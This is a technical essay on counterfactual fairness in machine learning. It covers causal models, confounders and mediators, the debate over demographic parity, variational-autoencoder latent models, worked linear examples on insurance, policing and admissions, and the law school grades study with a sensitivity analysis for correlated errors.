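# Counterfactual fairness with latent variables: confounders, mediators and what deep causal fairness models remove

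## Confounders, mediators and the definition of counterfactual fairness

A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race, sex or other sensitive attribute been different. This standard comes from machine learning, whose models now help lenders, insurers and employers decide whom to accept and what to charge. The models learn from records of past decisions and outcomes. Where those records reflect discrimination, a model that fits them well tends to reproduce it.

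Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan, and it knows each applicant's ethnic group, savings and employment status. In its records, members of one group defaulted more often than everyone else. The whole difference arises because some employers refuse to hire members of this group, and people without a job fall behind on repayments. An unemployed member of the group applies for a loan. Would the bank's prediction have been the same if this person had belonged to another group?

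Had the applicant belonged to another ethnic group, they might have had a job, so changing only the group on the form and rerunning the model does not answer the question. The bank needs to know what group membership affects and what about this applicant would have stayed the same. Deep-learning models of fairness are designed to capture what would have stayed the same in a hidden variable. A neural network infers this variable for each person, and the model uses it to make predictions. The models differ in what the variable represents, and the differences are hard to follow without some vocabulary from causal inference.

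A denotes the sensitive attribute (many papers call it the protected attribute), X the other observed features, Y the outcome and Ŷ the prediction.

### Causal models and interventions

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the criterion using Judea Pearl's definition of a causal model. A structural causal model has a set U of background variables, a set V of observable variables, and one function for each observable variable. The function computes the variable's value from other observable variables, called its parents, and from background variables. No observable variable affects a background variable. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) lists a fourth component, the probability distribution of U across the population. All the randomness in the model comes from U, because the functions determine every observable variable once the background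 variables have their values.

Kusner and colleagues give a version of the loan example in this form. Let M record whether the applicant has a job, and let a be the group that suffers discrimination. Two background variables matter for M, the applicant's qualifications and the employer's prejudice:

- M = 1 if the applicant is qualified and either the employer is unprejudiced or A ≠ a; otherwise M = 0.
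- Y depends on M and on a further background variable for everything else that can upset repayments, such as illness.

An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. If we set A to a′ and recompute the other variables, the value of Y for a person with background u is written Y<sub>A←a′</sub>(u). This differs from looking up people who happen to have A = a′, because they may also differ from the applicant in ways that A does not cause.

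A causal graph is a drawing of the model with an arrow from each parent to its child. The descendants of A are the variables reachable from A by following arrows forwards. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one. The loan graph A → M → Y has no arrow directly from A to Y, which means assuming that ethnic group affects default only through employment, a strong claim that a bank would have to defend.

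### Roles belong to pairs of variables

A confounder is a common cause of two variables and makes them associated even if neither causes the other. A mediator is a variable through which the attribute affects the outcome. Four small graphs cover most of the ways fairness models treat confounders and mediators.

| Graph | Role | Descendant of A? | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ← A → Y | A is a confounder of X and Y | It is A itself | Ethnic group affects both where people live and, through discrimination, whether they default |
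| X ← U → Y | U is a latent confounder of X and Y | No | An unrecorded habit of caution affects both savings and default |
| A ← C → Y | C is a confounder of A and Y | No | The region a family comes from affects both ethnic group and inherited wealth, and so default |
| A → M → Y | M is a mediator between A and Y | Yes | Ethnic group affects employment, which affects default |

"Latent" means that nobody has recorded the variable, so that a model has to infer it from its traces in the data.

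Each of these labels describes a variable's role in the relationship between two others. Employment mediates between ethnic group and default, but it also confounds the relationship between savings and default, because people without a job save less and default more. The attribute A can change roles in the same way. Suppose A affects X, and both affect Y. For an economist who wants to know the effect of X on Y, A is a confounder to adjust for. If the question is instead how A affects Y, X is a mediator in the same graph, and the influence of A is what is being studied. The phrase "remove the confounder" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper names the two variables whose relationship is confounded.

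Confounders C and mediators M also produce different kinds of association between the attribute A and the outcome. An association through M is an effect of A, whereas one through C is spurious, meaning it would persist even if A had no effect on anything. Plečko and Bareinboim build their general template, the standard fairness model, on this distinction. The analyst sorts the remaining observed variables into confounders and mediators and can leave the causal order within each set unspecified.

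In the graph A → X ← U, the attribute A and the background variable U are independent in the population but become dependent once X is known. In the loan model, an unemployed applicant from outside group a must be unqualified, since nothing else could have kept that person out of work, but an unemployed applicant from group a may be qualified. Inferring qualifications from employment therefore requires knowing A.

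### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features X = x and attribute A = a,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a\big)$$

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute can take. X here covers all the observed features, mediators included. The condition to the right of the bar is the same on both sides: it holds the facts about the actual person, and these determine what one may conclude about that person's U. Only the subscript changes. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) has a more direct version that puts U = u into the condition, so that one intervenes on A with the latent variable held fixed and compares the predictions.

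Computing the right-hand side takes three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction.

1. Abduction: infer the distribution of U from what is known about the person. The bank's applicant belongs to group a and has no job. Either this person is unqualified, or this person is qualified and met a prejudiced employer.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the constant a′.
3. Prediction: recompute the other variables from the changed equations and the inferred U. If the applicant is unqualified, nothing changes. If the applicant is qualified, the employer's prejudice no longer matters and M becomes 1.

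If half of all applicants are qualified and half of all employers are prejudiced, independently of each other, the chance that this applicant would have had a job in another group is one in three. A predictor that uses employment as an input and rates jobless applicants as worse risks is therefore not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues note that even a perfect predictor, one equal to Y, is not counterfactually fair when A is a cause of Y, because the outcome itself would have been different in another group.

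Changing only the attribute skips most of step 3. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a man with a 60% probability of getting a loan, where the test is whether the probability would still be 60% for a woman. If the features that depend on sex stay fixed, this test reduces to individual fairness, the older requirement that similar people get similar predictions.

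Kusner and colleagues prove a lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of variables that are not descendants of A, so the bank may use any such variables. To see why, let W be one of them. Abduction uses the same facts on both sides of the definition, so it yields the same distribution of U. The action changes only the equation for A. Since no chain of arrows leads from A to W, the value of A does not enter any equation used to compute W. W therefore has the same distribution whether A is a or a′, and so does any function of such variables. Background variables qualify because nothing observable affects them, so any predictor of the form Ŷ = g(U) is counterfactually fair.

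The lemma gives a sufficient condition. A descendant of A can still serve as an input if the overall dependence of the prediction on A cancels out, though Kusner and colleagues remark that it will not in general. Descendants also have a second, more important use. The bank cannot see qualifications and has to infer them, and employment is part of the evidence. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, stresses this point as one of the original authors: a predictor may draw on mediators as long as they serve to infer the background variables. The original training procedure works this way. For each person it samples values of U given x and a, and then it fits g to predict Y from those samples and from any observed non-descendants. (A bank that considers joblessness a fair ground for refusal, whatever its cause, wants something weaker, namely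 path-specific fairness, which blocks the effect of A only along the paths judged unfair.)

Counterfactual fairness compares one person in two situations, although nobody can observe the counterfactual one, because criteria that don't make this comparison can give the wrong answer. One such criterion requires predictions to have the same distribution across the population when everyone's A is set to a as when everyone's A is set to a′. Kusner and colleagues object that this constrains an average, so a predictor could pass while discriminating strongly against half of the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half. Another criterion requires two people with the same features to get the same prediction, which can rule out a counterfactually fair predictor. Let X = A + U and Ŷ = λU. This predictor is counterfactually fair by the lemma, but two people from different groups who share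 the same X must have different values of U, so their predictions differ by λ times the gap between a and a′.

Silva raises a more practical objection to his own criterion. Suppose customers will avoid a business because of its owner's ethnic background. A counterfactually fair score ignores this, but the risk of failure is real, and it is not obvious that a loan would help her. Silva suggests checking the ordinary prediction for extreme cases and ranking the remaining applicants by the fair one. He would also have governments, charities or tax incentives to banks cover part of the loss if a business fails. This answer seems reasonable, but it implies that the criterion covers only the prediction and that who pays for the consequences must be decided separately.

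### Ignoring the attribute, and equalising the groups

The simplest alternative to counterfactual fairness is fairness through unawareness, which requires only that the predictor not use A explicitly. The bank can satisfy it by deleting the column for A, but the employment data still carries the effect of the employers' prejudice. Without A, the bank also can't infer qualifications from employment. In some models, such as the one for an insurer that charges more for red cars, a regression on X alone is unfair, but adding A makes it fair.

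Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). It involves no causal model, and anyone with a table of predictions can check it. How far it differs from counterfactual fairness is disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are nearly the same, and offered a proof in each direction.

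Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if U is independent of A, which Rosenblatt and Witter infer from the absence of arrows into either one in the usual graphs. Under this assumption, averaging both sides of the definition over the features found in group a gives the distribution of predictions with A set to a on the left and with A set to a′ on the right, and the definition makes them equal. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for university admissions without confounding. The implication fails when the attribute and outcome have a common cause C. A counterfactually fair predictor may use C because it is not a descendant of A, but C differs between the groups, so the predictions will too.

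The converse, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, is contentious. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the latent variable u, and define a new predictor that returns u. Changing A while holding u fixed does not change the new predictor's output, so it satisfies counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that this confuses a mathematical construct with a cause, because u is calculated from A and X and is not a background variable, even if it is labelled as one.

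He backs this up with a counterexample. Suppose each person has two potential credit scores, one for each value of A, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The bank standardises each score within the applicant's own group:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

The result has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds exactly. Suppose someone in group 0 has a standardised score of z. Had they been in group 1, their standardised score would have been drawn from a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². That score is certain to equal z only if ρ = 1, meaning that everyone would keep their rank if they changed groups. No one observes both scores for the same person, so ρ cannot be estimated from any amount of data.

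Silva has the stronger argument. Rosenblatt and Witter state that they build a causal model of their own choice around a given predictor, and their result depends on being free to do so. A bank that has already committed to a model of how its applicants came to be employed or unemployed can't choose another to suit its predictor. The disagreement matters beyond demographic parity, because producing a latent variable by fitting a neural network to data leaves the same freedom.

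### Variational autoencoders

The network is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as a general method for models with latent variables. They assume that each data point arose in two steps. First, a latent value u was drawn from a fixed distribution p(u), called the prior, which is usually a standard normal distribution in several dimensions. Then the observed x was drawn from a distribution p(x | u). A neural network called the decoder takes u and returns the parameters of p(x | u).

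Fitting the decoder ought to mean maximising log p(x), the log-probability of the observed data. That requires an integral over all possible u, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network, and so is the exact distribution of u given x. Kingma and Welling therefore train a second network, the encoder, to approximate it. The encoder takes x and returns the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution q(u | x), its guess at which latent values could have produced this x. The two networks train together on a lower bound:

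$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(u\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid u)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(u\mid x)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the model reconstructs x. The model encodes x, samples a u from the resulting distribution and decodes it, and the term is higher when the original x is more probable under the decoder's output. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they coincide. It acts as a regulariser by pulling each person's q(u | x) towards the prior. Without it, the encoder could assign every data point its own tiny region and act almost as a lookup table. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the divergence between q(u | x) and the true distribution of u given x, so a better encoder makes the bound tighter.

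Sampling would normally block the gradients needed for training. Kingma and Welling avoid this by writing u = μ + σε, where the encoder outputs μ and σ, and ε is noise from a fixed distribution. The randomness then comes only from ε, so gradients can flow through μ and σ.

This becomes a fairness model when both networks also receive the attribute, so that the encoder computes q(u | x, a) and the decoder computes p(x | u, a). *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) matches the parts to Pearl's three steps. The encoder performs abduction, swapping a for another value is the action, and the decoder makes the prediction. A classifier that takes only u then looks like g(U) in the lemma.

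It is g(U) only if u is the background variable, and the training bound rewards a good fit to the observed data without regard to causes. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) show in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that a good fit does not determine u. Rotating a standard normal latent variable leaves its distribution unchanged. If the decoder first undoes the rotation, the fit to the data is also unchanged, but each x now comes from a different u. They prove that every model whose prior does not depend on another observed variable has this defect.

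Rotating everyone's latent codes in the same way does not affect fairness, because the decoder translates the new codes back and the counterfactuals stay the same. A change that differs between groups can alter them. Suppose u is a single number that represents caution with money, and its sign is reversed in one group only. Because the prior is symmetric, the decoder can fit both groups as well as before, and u is still independent of A. But the most cautious member of one group now has the same code as the most reckless member of the other, so a predictor that uses only u will treat them alike. This is the case where Silva's unknown ρ takes its extreme value of −1. Networks that share most of their weights between groups are unlikely to learn such a reversal, but the fit would not reveal subtler mismatches either.

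Penalizing dependence between u and A does not fix this. Such penalties are still common. For example, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a "Fair VAE" that compresses each person's features into one latent number and adds a penalty to make that number independent of the attribute. Kusner and colleagues had already objected that the penalty in an early relative of this approach was neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. The sign reversal shows why independence cannot be sufficient.

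Khemakhem and colleagues show that if the prior depends on an additional observed variable, such as a class label or a time index, then under further conditions the model recovers the latent variables up to simple transformations. The attribute A is an awkward choice for that variable, because a prior that depends on A makes U depend on A.

The problem does more harm in some settings than in others. In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) tested a VAE built to estimate causal effects on synthetic and real data. It worked reliably in some simple settings but gave wrong effects when the latent variable was misspecified or the data were complex. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) has the more modest goal of finding a representation good enough to identify the one causal quantity of interest, without recovering the true latent variables.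 For counterfactual fairness, that quantity is the prediction the same person would have received in another group, but Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that observational data alone almost never determine such quantities.

The missing information has to come from assumptions about which features A affects, whether U and A share a cause, and whether a given value of u means the same thing in every group. Kusner and colleagues say that even experiments on every variable could not in general refute their structural equations. They advise treating the equations as conjectures, open to revision when someone measures a previously hidden variable.

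## The red car: one linear model, three causal structures

Assumptions about causes matter even when there is no neural network and the latent variable can be computed exactly. Kusner and colleagues show this with three linear examples, about car insurance, policing and success after university. In all three, a regression on the same two inputs reproduces the outcome perfectly, but the regression is counterfactually fair only in the insurance example.

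Kusner and colleagues use symbols, but numbers make the examples easier to follow. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let U be independent of A with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X = 2A + U. A person with A = 1 and U = 1 has X = 3. With A = 0 and the same U, that person would have had X = 1. A fair predictor must therefore make the same prediction for X = 3, A = 1 as for X = 1, A = 0.

### Red cars: U is a latent confounder

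An insurer wants to predict each driver's accident rate Y. Aggressive driving U, which nobody records, causes both accidents and a taste for red cars X. Members of one race, A = 1, like red cars more than other people, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The graph is A → X ← U → Y, so U is a latent confounder of X and Y. Let Y = 3U, measured as a difference from the average driver.

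Suppose the insurer leaves race out and regresses accidents on X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is 3/2 = 1.5, and the prediction is 1.5X − 1.5. Half of the variance in X comes from race, which is unrelated to accidents. The other half comes from aggression, where one more unit of X goes with three more units of Y, so the slope is the average of 0 and 3.

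This gives our driver a prediction of 3, which happens to be correct. If the driver had belonged to the other group, with the same aggression and accidents, the prediction would have been 0. On average, the insurer overestimates one group by 1.5 and underestimates the other by the same amount.

Adding race to the regression gives 3X − 6A. This equals 3(X − 2A), which is 3U, so the prediction is 3 whichever group the driver belongs to. Changing A from 1 to 0 raises the prediction by 6 through the −6A term and lowers it by 6 through the 3X term, because X falls by 2.

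The insurer has to use race to make a prediction that doesn't depend on it, because a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in a group that likes red cars anyway, much as joblessness was weaker evidence about loan applicants who faced prejudice. Of two drivers with X = 3, the one from group 1 has U = 1 and the one from group 0 has U = 3, so the insurer rightly predicts 3 for the first and 9 for the second.

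An auditor who changed only the entry for race would wrongly conclude that the fair regression discriminates and the unfair one does not, because the prediction would change by 6 in the first and stay the same in the second. The law can also classify the fair regression as discriminatory. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, report that EU rules forbid insurers to price on sex, directly or indirectly, and they count any price that explicitly depends on the protected attribute as direct discrimination. If A were sex, the fair regression, 3X − 6A, would meet that definition.

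### High-crime regions: X is also a mediator

A city wants to estimate crime rates by neighbourhood to decide where to send police. Its analyst merges a register of residents, which gives each person's race A and neighbourhood X, with police records of arrests Y. Segregated housing makes X depend on A. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so in this example X affects Y. U stands for the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that influence both where people live and how likely they are to be arrested. Kusner and colleagues stress that someone without an arrest record may have committed a crime and not been caught.

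Let X measure how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, and let Y = 3U + X. Regressing Y on X and A gives 4X − 6A, which again fits perfectly. The prediction for our person is 6. It would have been 4 if they had been in the other group, because they would have lived somewhere with fewer patrols.

As in the insurer's case, the term −6A corrects for the effect of race on X, so that this effect isn't counted as high U. But race now also affects the outcome through the neighbourhood, and a regression that predicts arrests accurately has to include that effect. The best predictor from U alone is 4U + 1, which gives 5 in both cases. It keeps the patrols that U accounts for and replaces the contribution of race with its population average.

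### University success: A is a confounder of X and Y

A university wants to predict how successful its students will be after they graduate. It has their grades and exam results X. It believes that discrimination makes gender A affect both these results and later success Y, and that latent talent U independently affects both. Grades do not affect success. Let Y = 3U + 2A.

A is now a confounder of X and Y, and a statistician studying grades and success would adjust for it. Regressing on X alone gives a slope of 2. With A included, the regression is 3X − 4A and the slope on X is 3. This is the right answer to a specific question: how much more successful is a student than another of the same gender whose grades are one unit lower? (It is not the causal effect of grades, which is zero. Talent also confounds grades and success, and the university can't adjust for talent directly.)

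Adjusting for A corrects the estimate of how X relates to Y, but the prediction still depends on A. It is 5 for our student and 3 for the same student in the other group. The coefficient on A is −4 because the regression subtracts 6 to undo the effect of gender on grades and adds 2 because gender affects success. Least squares uses A because it helps to predict Y.

The table gives the prediction for our person, followed by the prediction had A been 0.

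| | Red cars, Y = 3U | High-crime regions, Y = 3U + X | University success, Y = 3U + 2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on X alone | 1.5X − 1.5: 3, 0 | 2.5X − 1.5: 6, 1 | 2X − 1: 5, 1 |
| Regression on X and A | 3X − 6A: 3, 3 | 4X − 6A: 6, 4 | 3X − 4A: 5, 3 |
| Best predictor from U alone | 3U: 3, 3 | 4U + 1: 5, 5 | 3U + 1: 4, 4 |

### The general formula

All three examples are special cases of one model:

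$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U + \theta X + \eta A$$

The insurer has θ = η = 0, the city has η = 0 and the university has θ = 0. If β is not zero, the first equation gives U = (X − αA)/β. Substituting this into the second gives

$$Y = \Big(\frac{\gamma}{\beta}+\theta\Big)X + \Big(\eta-\frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}\Big)A$$

There is no noise, so least squares on X and A finds exactly these coefficients. To see what happens when A changes and U stays the same, write the prediction in terms of U and A:

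$$\hat{Y} = (\gamma+\beta\theta)\,U + (\alpha\theta+\eta)\,A$$

The last coefficient is the shift in the prediction when A goes from 0 to 1. It is zero for the insurer, αθ for the city and η for the university.

The supplement to Kusner and colleagues' paper has the same coefficients on A but different ones on U: γ − α²θv<sub>A</sub>/(βv<sub>U</sub>) for the city and γ − αηv<sub>A</sub>/(βv<sub>U</sub>) for the university, where v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>U</sub> are the variances of A and U. With the numbers above, both predictors would be 2U + 2A, and our person would get 4 instead of the correct 6 and 5. Updating the covariance of A and Y for the new equation but leaving the covariance of X and Y at its red-car value produces the printed formulas, so this is probably a slip. It doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, which depend only on the coefficients on A.

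The formula also shows that data on A, X and Y cannot distinguish a mediator from a direct effect in this model. The city's equation Y = 3U + X is the same as Y = 4U + 2A, in which the neighbourhood has no effect on arrests and race affects them directly. Counterfactual fairness removes both kinds of effect, so the fair predictor is 4U + 1 either way, but the distinction matters to anyone who would let some mediators influence the prediction. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives the example of a driving licence that depends on measured driving ability, where the prediction violates counterfactual fairness if the protected attribute affects that ability.

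### What each repair removes

Several methods can repair a regression that is unfair to a group, and they are easy to confuse because most begin by fitting a model that includes A.

One repair corrects the coefficient on X. If the model leaves out A, this coefficient picks up part of A's effect, a problem called omitted variable bias. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) recommends fitting a salary model on both education and ethnicity, then deleting the ethnicity term. Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, do the same for features they consider legitimate. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) averages the fitted price over the attribute's distribution, which is equivalent in a linear model once the variables are centred.

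Johnson and colleagues give a worked example with 1,000 loans. One group has less education on average and, at each level of education, a default rate 10 percentage points higher. A model that omits group predicts default rates of 47.5% for low education and 12.5% for high education, a gap of 35 points. Within each group, the gap is only 30 points. Fitting the model with group included and then averaging over group gives 45.5% and 15.5%, which is again a gap of 30 points.

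In the red-car example, this repair averages 3X − 6A over the two groups, which gives 3X − 3. Our driver's prediction is then 6, and in the other group it would have been 0. This shift is twice as large as when race is ignored altogether, because the repair keeps the steeper slope but drops the −6A term that corrected for it. The mean squared error is 9, no better than charging everyone the same price. An insurer that believes the red-car graph should not call this price fair, though the repair does meet its narrower aim of not using X to guess A.

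On real data the change can be small. In *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019) predicted which people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000, with gender and race as the sensitive attributes. They measured the average gap between the predictions the same people would get in the advantaged group and in the disadvantaged group. The gap was 16.2 percentage points for an ordinary model, 14.8 for a model without the attributes, and 14.1 for a model fitted with the attributes and then averaged over them.

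Auditors use the bias in the coefficient as a diagnostic, because if the coefficient on X changes when A is added to the regression, X may be acting as a proxy for A. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied this test to premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. They argue that the usual version overstates the uncertainty in the change because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both are fitted to the same prices. They flagged no insurers with the usual formula. With their corrected formula, they found a statistically significant change for all 34, and for 16 the change was also large enough to flag. They present this as an illustration because the data are by zip code and the protected attribute is estimated.

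The test uses prices rather than accidents, which limits what it can find. Our insurer that ignores race charges 1.5X − 1.5. If the auditor's regressions include X, adding A changes nothing, because the price is a function of X alone. To find an effect of A, the auditor would have to decide beforehand that a taste for red cars is not a legitimate reason to charge more, and leave X out.

A different repair subtracts the part of X that A predicts. Johnson and colleagues use it for features they call suspect, meaning that group differences in them may reflect discrimination. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*, subtract the group's mean and add back the overall mean, which turns our X into U + 1. They imagine a girl with a test score of 85 who would have scored 95 with the educational resources her brothers had. By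 their reasoning, she should have a better chance of admission than a boy who scored 85.

Chen and colleagues prove that subtracting means gives counterfactually fair decisions if U has the same effect on X in every group. If X were 2A + (1 + A)U, someone with U = 1 would be 2 above the group mean when A = 1 but 1 above it when A = 0. Matching people by their rank within each group solves this, as long as U changes X in the same direction in every group. This assumes that everyone would keep their rank if their group changed, which is the case ρ = 1 in Silva's credit score example.

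Features with only two values cause a more basic problem. In the loan example, subtracting group means gives predicted default rates of 39% and 9% in the less educated group, and 53.5% and 23.5% in the other. The group averages are equal, which is what Johnson and colleagues want. But the two groups have no predicted value in common, so every borrower's prediction would change if their group changed.

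Even if the university removes A's effect from X perfectly, its predictions can still depend on A if A remains an input. If it regresses success on X − 2A and A, it gets 3(X − 2A) + 2A, which gives the same predictions as before, 5 and 3. To remove A's whole effect on the prediction, it has to use X − 2A as the only input.

Wang and colleagues remove the gap in another way. They start from the averaged predictor and also average over the values X would take in each group. For the driver, these values are 3 and 1. Their mean is 2, so 3X − 3 gives 3 in both cases. In the census data, this second step lowered accuracy only from 77.4% to 77.1% and reduced the gap from 14.1 to 0, though the zero depends on their causal model.

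Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that if A and U are independent and X determines U within each group, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor is a weighted average of two unrestricted predictions, one for the actual person and one for the same person in the other group. Each prediction is weighted by its group's share of the population. For the city, half of 6 plus half of 4 is 5, as in the table. Requiring fairness raises the mean squared error by the variance of A times the average squared difference between the groups' predictions at a given U. This increase is 0.25 × 2² = 1 for the city and the university, and zero for the insurer.

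All this requires knowing how much A affects X. Zhou and colleagues show that the remaining shift is at most the error in the counterfactual X times the steepness of the predictor. Suppose the city believes race changes X by 1.5 when the true change is 2. The error is 0.5 and the slope of 4X − 6A in X is 4, so the bound is 2. The averaged predictions are then 6 and 4, the same as before the repair. The city could catch this mistake by comparing the average X in the two groups, but only because A and U are independent in this model.

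## Law school grades: predicting from latent knowledge

In the three linear examples, anyone who knew A, X and the coefficients could calculate U exactly. Real records contain noise, so a model can usually only estimate U. Kusner and colleagues tried this on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. The survey records each student's race, sex, college grade-point average (GPA), law school entrance exam score (LSAT) and average grade in the first year of law school. A school would like to predict applicants' first-year average, Y, without the prediction depending on race or sex.

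### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three levels at which one can build a counterfactually fair predictor. Higher levels require stronger assumptions but let the predictor use more of the information in the data.

- At level 1, the predictor uses only observed features that are not descendants of A. The analyst has to know which features A affects, but needs no equations.
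- At level 2, the analyst assumes that latent variables influence the observed ones, with some randomness left over. The data then narrow down each person's U without fixing it.
- At level 3, each observed variable equals a function of its parents plus an error term. Subtracting the function from the observed value gives the error exactly, and the errors serve as U.

Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect GPA, LSAT scores and first-year grades, so the law school has no observed features it can use for prediction at Level 1.

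For level 2, they assume that a single latent variable, the student's knowledge U, lies behind all three results. If A stands for race and sex together, the model is

$$\begin{aligned} U &\sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)\\ \mathrm{GPA} &\sim \mathcal{N}(b_G+\lambda_G U+\beta_G\cdot A,\ \sigma_G)\\ \mathrm{LSAT} &\sim \mathrm{Poisson}\big(\exp(b_L+\lambda_L U+\beta_L\cdot A)\big)\\ Y &\sim \mathcal{N}(\lambda_F U+\beta_F\cdot A,\ 1)\end{aligned}$$

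The λ coefficients measure how strongly knowledge raises each result, and the β coefficients measure the effects of race and sex. Kusner and colleagues fit the model with Stan, a program that draws samples of the unknown quantities given the data. This produces a range of plausible values of U for each student. The values are high if the student's GPA and LSAT score are high for their race and sex. A second model then predicts first-year grades from U alone.

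The level 3 method regresses GPA on race and sex and keeps the residual ε<sub>G</sub>, the part of GPA that the regression does not explain. It does the same for the LSAT and predicts first-year grades from the two residuals. This applies the group-mean subtraction from the red-car example to two features.

They trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
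|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Latent knowledge (level 2) | U | 0.929 |
| Error terms (level 3) | ε<sub>G</sub>, ε<sub>L</sub> | 0.918 |

Predicting from knowledge (level 2) raises the prediction error by 6.4% over the full model, and predicting from the error terms (level 3) raises it by 5.2%. Level 3 does better because it keeps everything in the GPA and LSAT score that race and sex do not predict, whereas level 2 treats part of it as noise. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that predicts the average grade for every student, so it doesn't show how much either fair model has learned about individual students.

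Like the university's regression on X and A, the full model is more accurate but not fair. To check this, Kusner and colleagues took the level-2 model as the truth, used it to generate students with their actual race and sex and then with one of the two changed, and compared the predictions. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed, and the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference to either. The fitted coefficients for men and women were similar, at 0.93 and 1.06 for GPA and 1.1 for both on the LSAT. The comparison is between distributions over all students, so a shift shows unfairness, but the absence of one would not prove fairness to each student.

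### What "knowledge" leaves out

In the level-2 model, U has the same distribution for every race and both sexes. Average differences between races or between the sexes cannot show that this assumption is wrong, because the β terms absorb them.

Suppose one racial group scores lower on the LSAT on average. The questions may favour other students, the group's schools may have taught them less, or their families may have had less money for tutoring, for reasons that go back generations. The model puts all of these effects into β<sub>L</sub>, and U measures how well a student did compared with others of the same race and sex. "Knowledge" is therefore a misleading name for U, since a student who learned less at a bad school doesn't get a lower U if the rest of the group went to equally bad schools.

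Counterfactual fairness requires this for unequal schooling, because schooling is a mediator. Family wealth is a harder case, because if it is a common cause of race and grades in the model, a fair predictor may use it, but a U that is independent of race cannot include it. Kusner and colleagues say that in such cases one should usually extend the set of protected attributes, A, to include their causes. For example, if race is protected and the mother's race is a cause of it, the mother's race belongs in A too.

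Rosenblatt and Witter defend independence on moral grounds. They take latent variables to represent what is within a person's control, so letting these depend on race would mean that a person's worthiness depends on race. But whether unequal schools leave students with unequal knowledge is a question of fact, and assuming independence doesn't answer it.

They also tested whether the estimated latent variables are independent of A. They divided the students into four groups by race and sex and compared the groups' ranks with a Kruskal–Wallis test. For latent knowledge, the p-value was 0.95, so there was no detectable difference between the groups. This is weak evidence of independence, because the model starts from the same distribution of U in every group and fits the effects of race and sex around it. For the level-3 residuals, the p-values were 0.013 for GPA and about 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>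 for the LSAT. A regression makes the residuals average zero for each race and each sex, but it doesn't give them the same spread or shape, so scoring five points above expectation may be much more common in one group than in another.

### When the errors are correlated

The model assumes that the errors are independent of each other as well as of A. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if they are not independent of each other. In the paper's version of the law school model, race affects GPA and the LSAT, and GPA also affects the LSAT. If something unrecorded, such as a habit of studying, raises both GPA and LSAT scores, it is a latent confounder, and the two errors have a correlation p. Its effect on LSAT scores is hard to separate from the effect of GPA itself.

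Their procedure compares two models. The school builds its predictor using Model A, which assumes p = 0. Model B has a nonzero p and stands in for the real world.

1. Fit model A, calculate each student's residuals and train a predictor on them.
2. Choose a value of p and fit model B to the same data.
3. Use model B to generate the GPA and LSAT score each student would have had as a member of another race.
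4. Calculate residuals from these results with model A, and feed them to the predictor.
5. Take the squared difference between each student's two predictions and average it over all students.

The result measures counterfactual unfairness. With only two features, the worst unfairness for correlations up to a given limit occurs at the limit, so one curve shows the whole range. p cannot be determined from the data, so an expert has to judge how large it could plausibly be.

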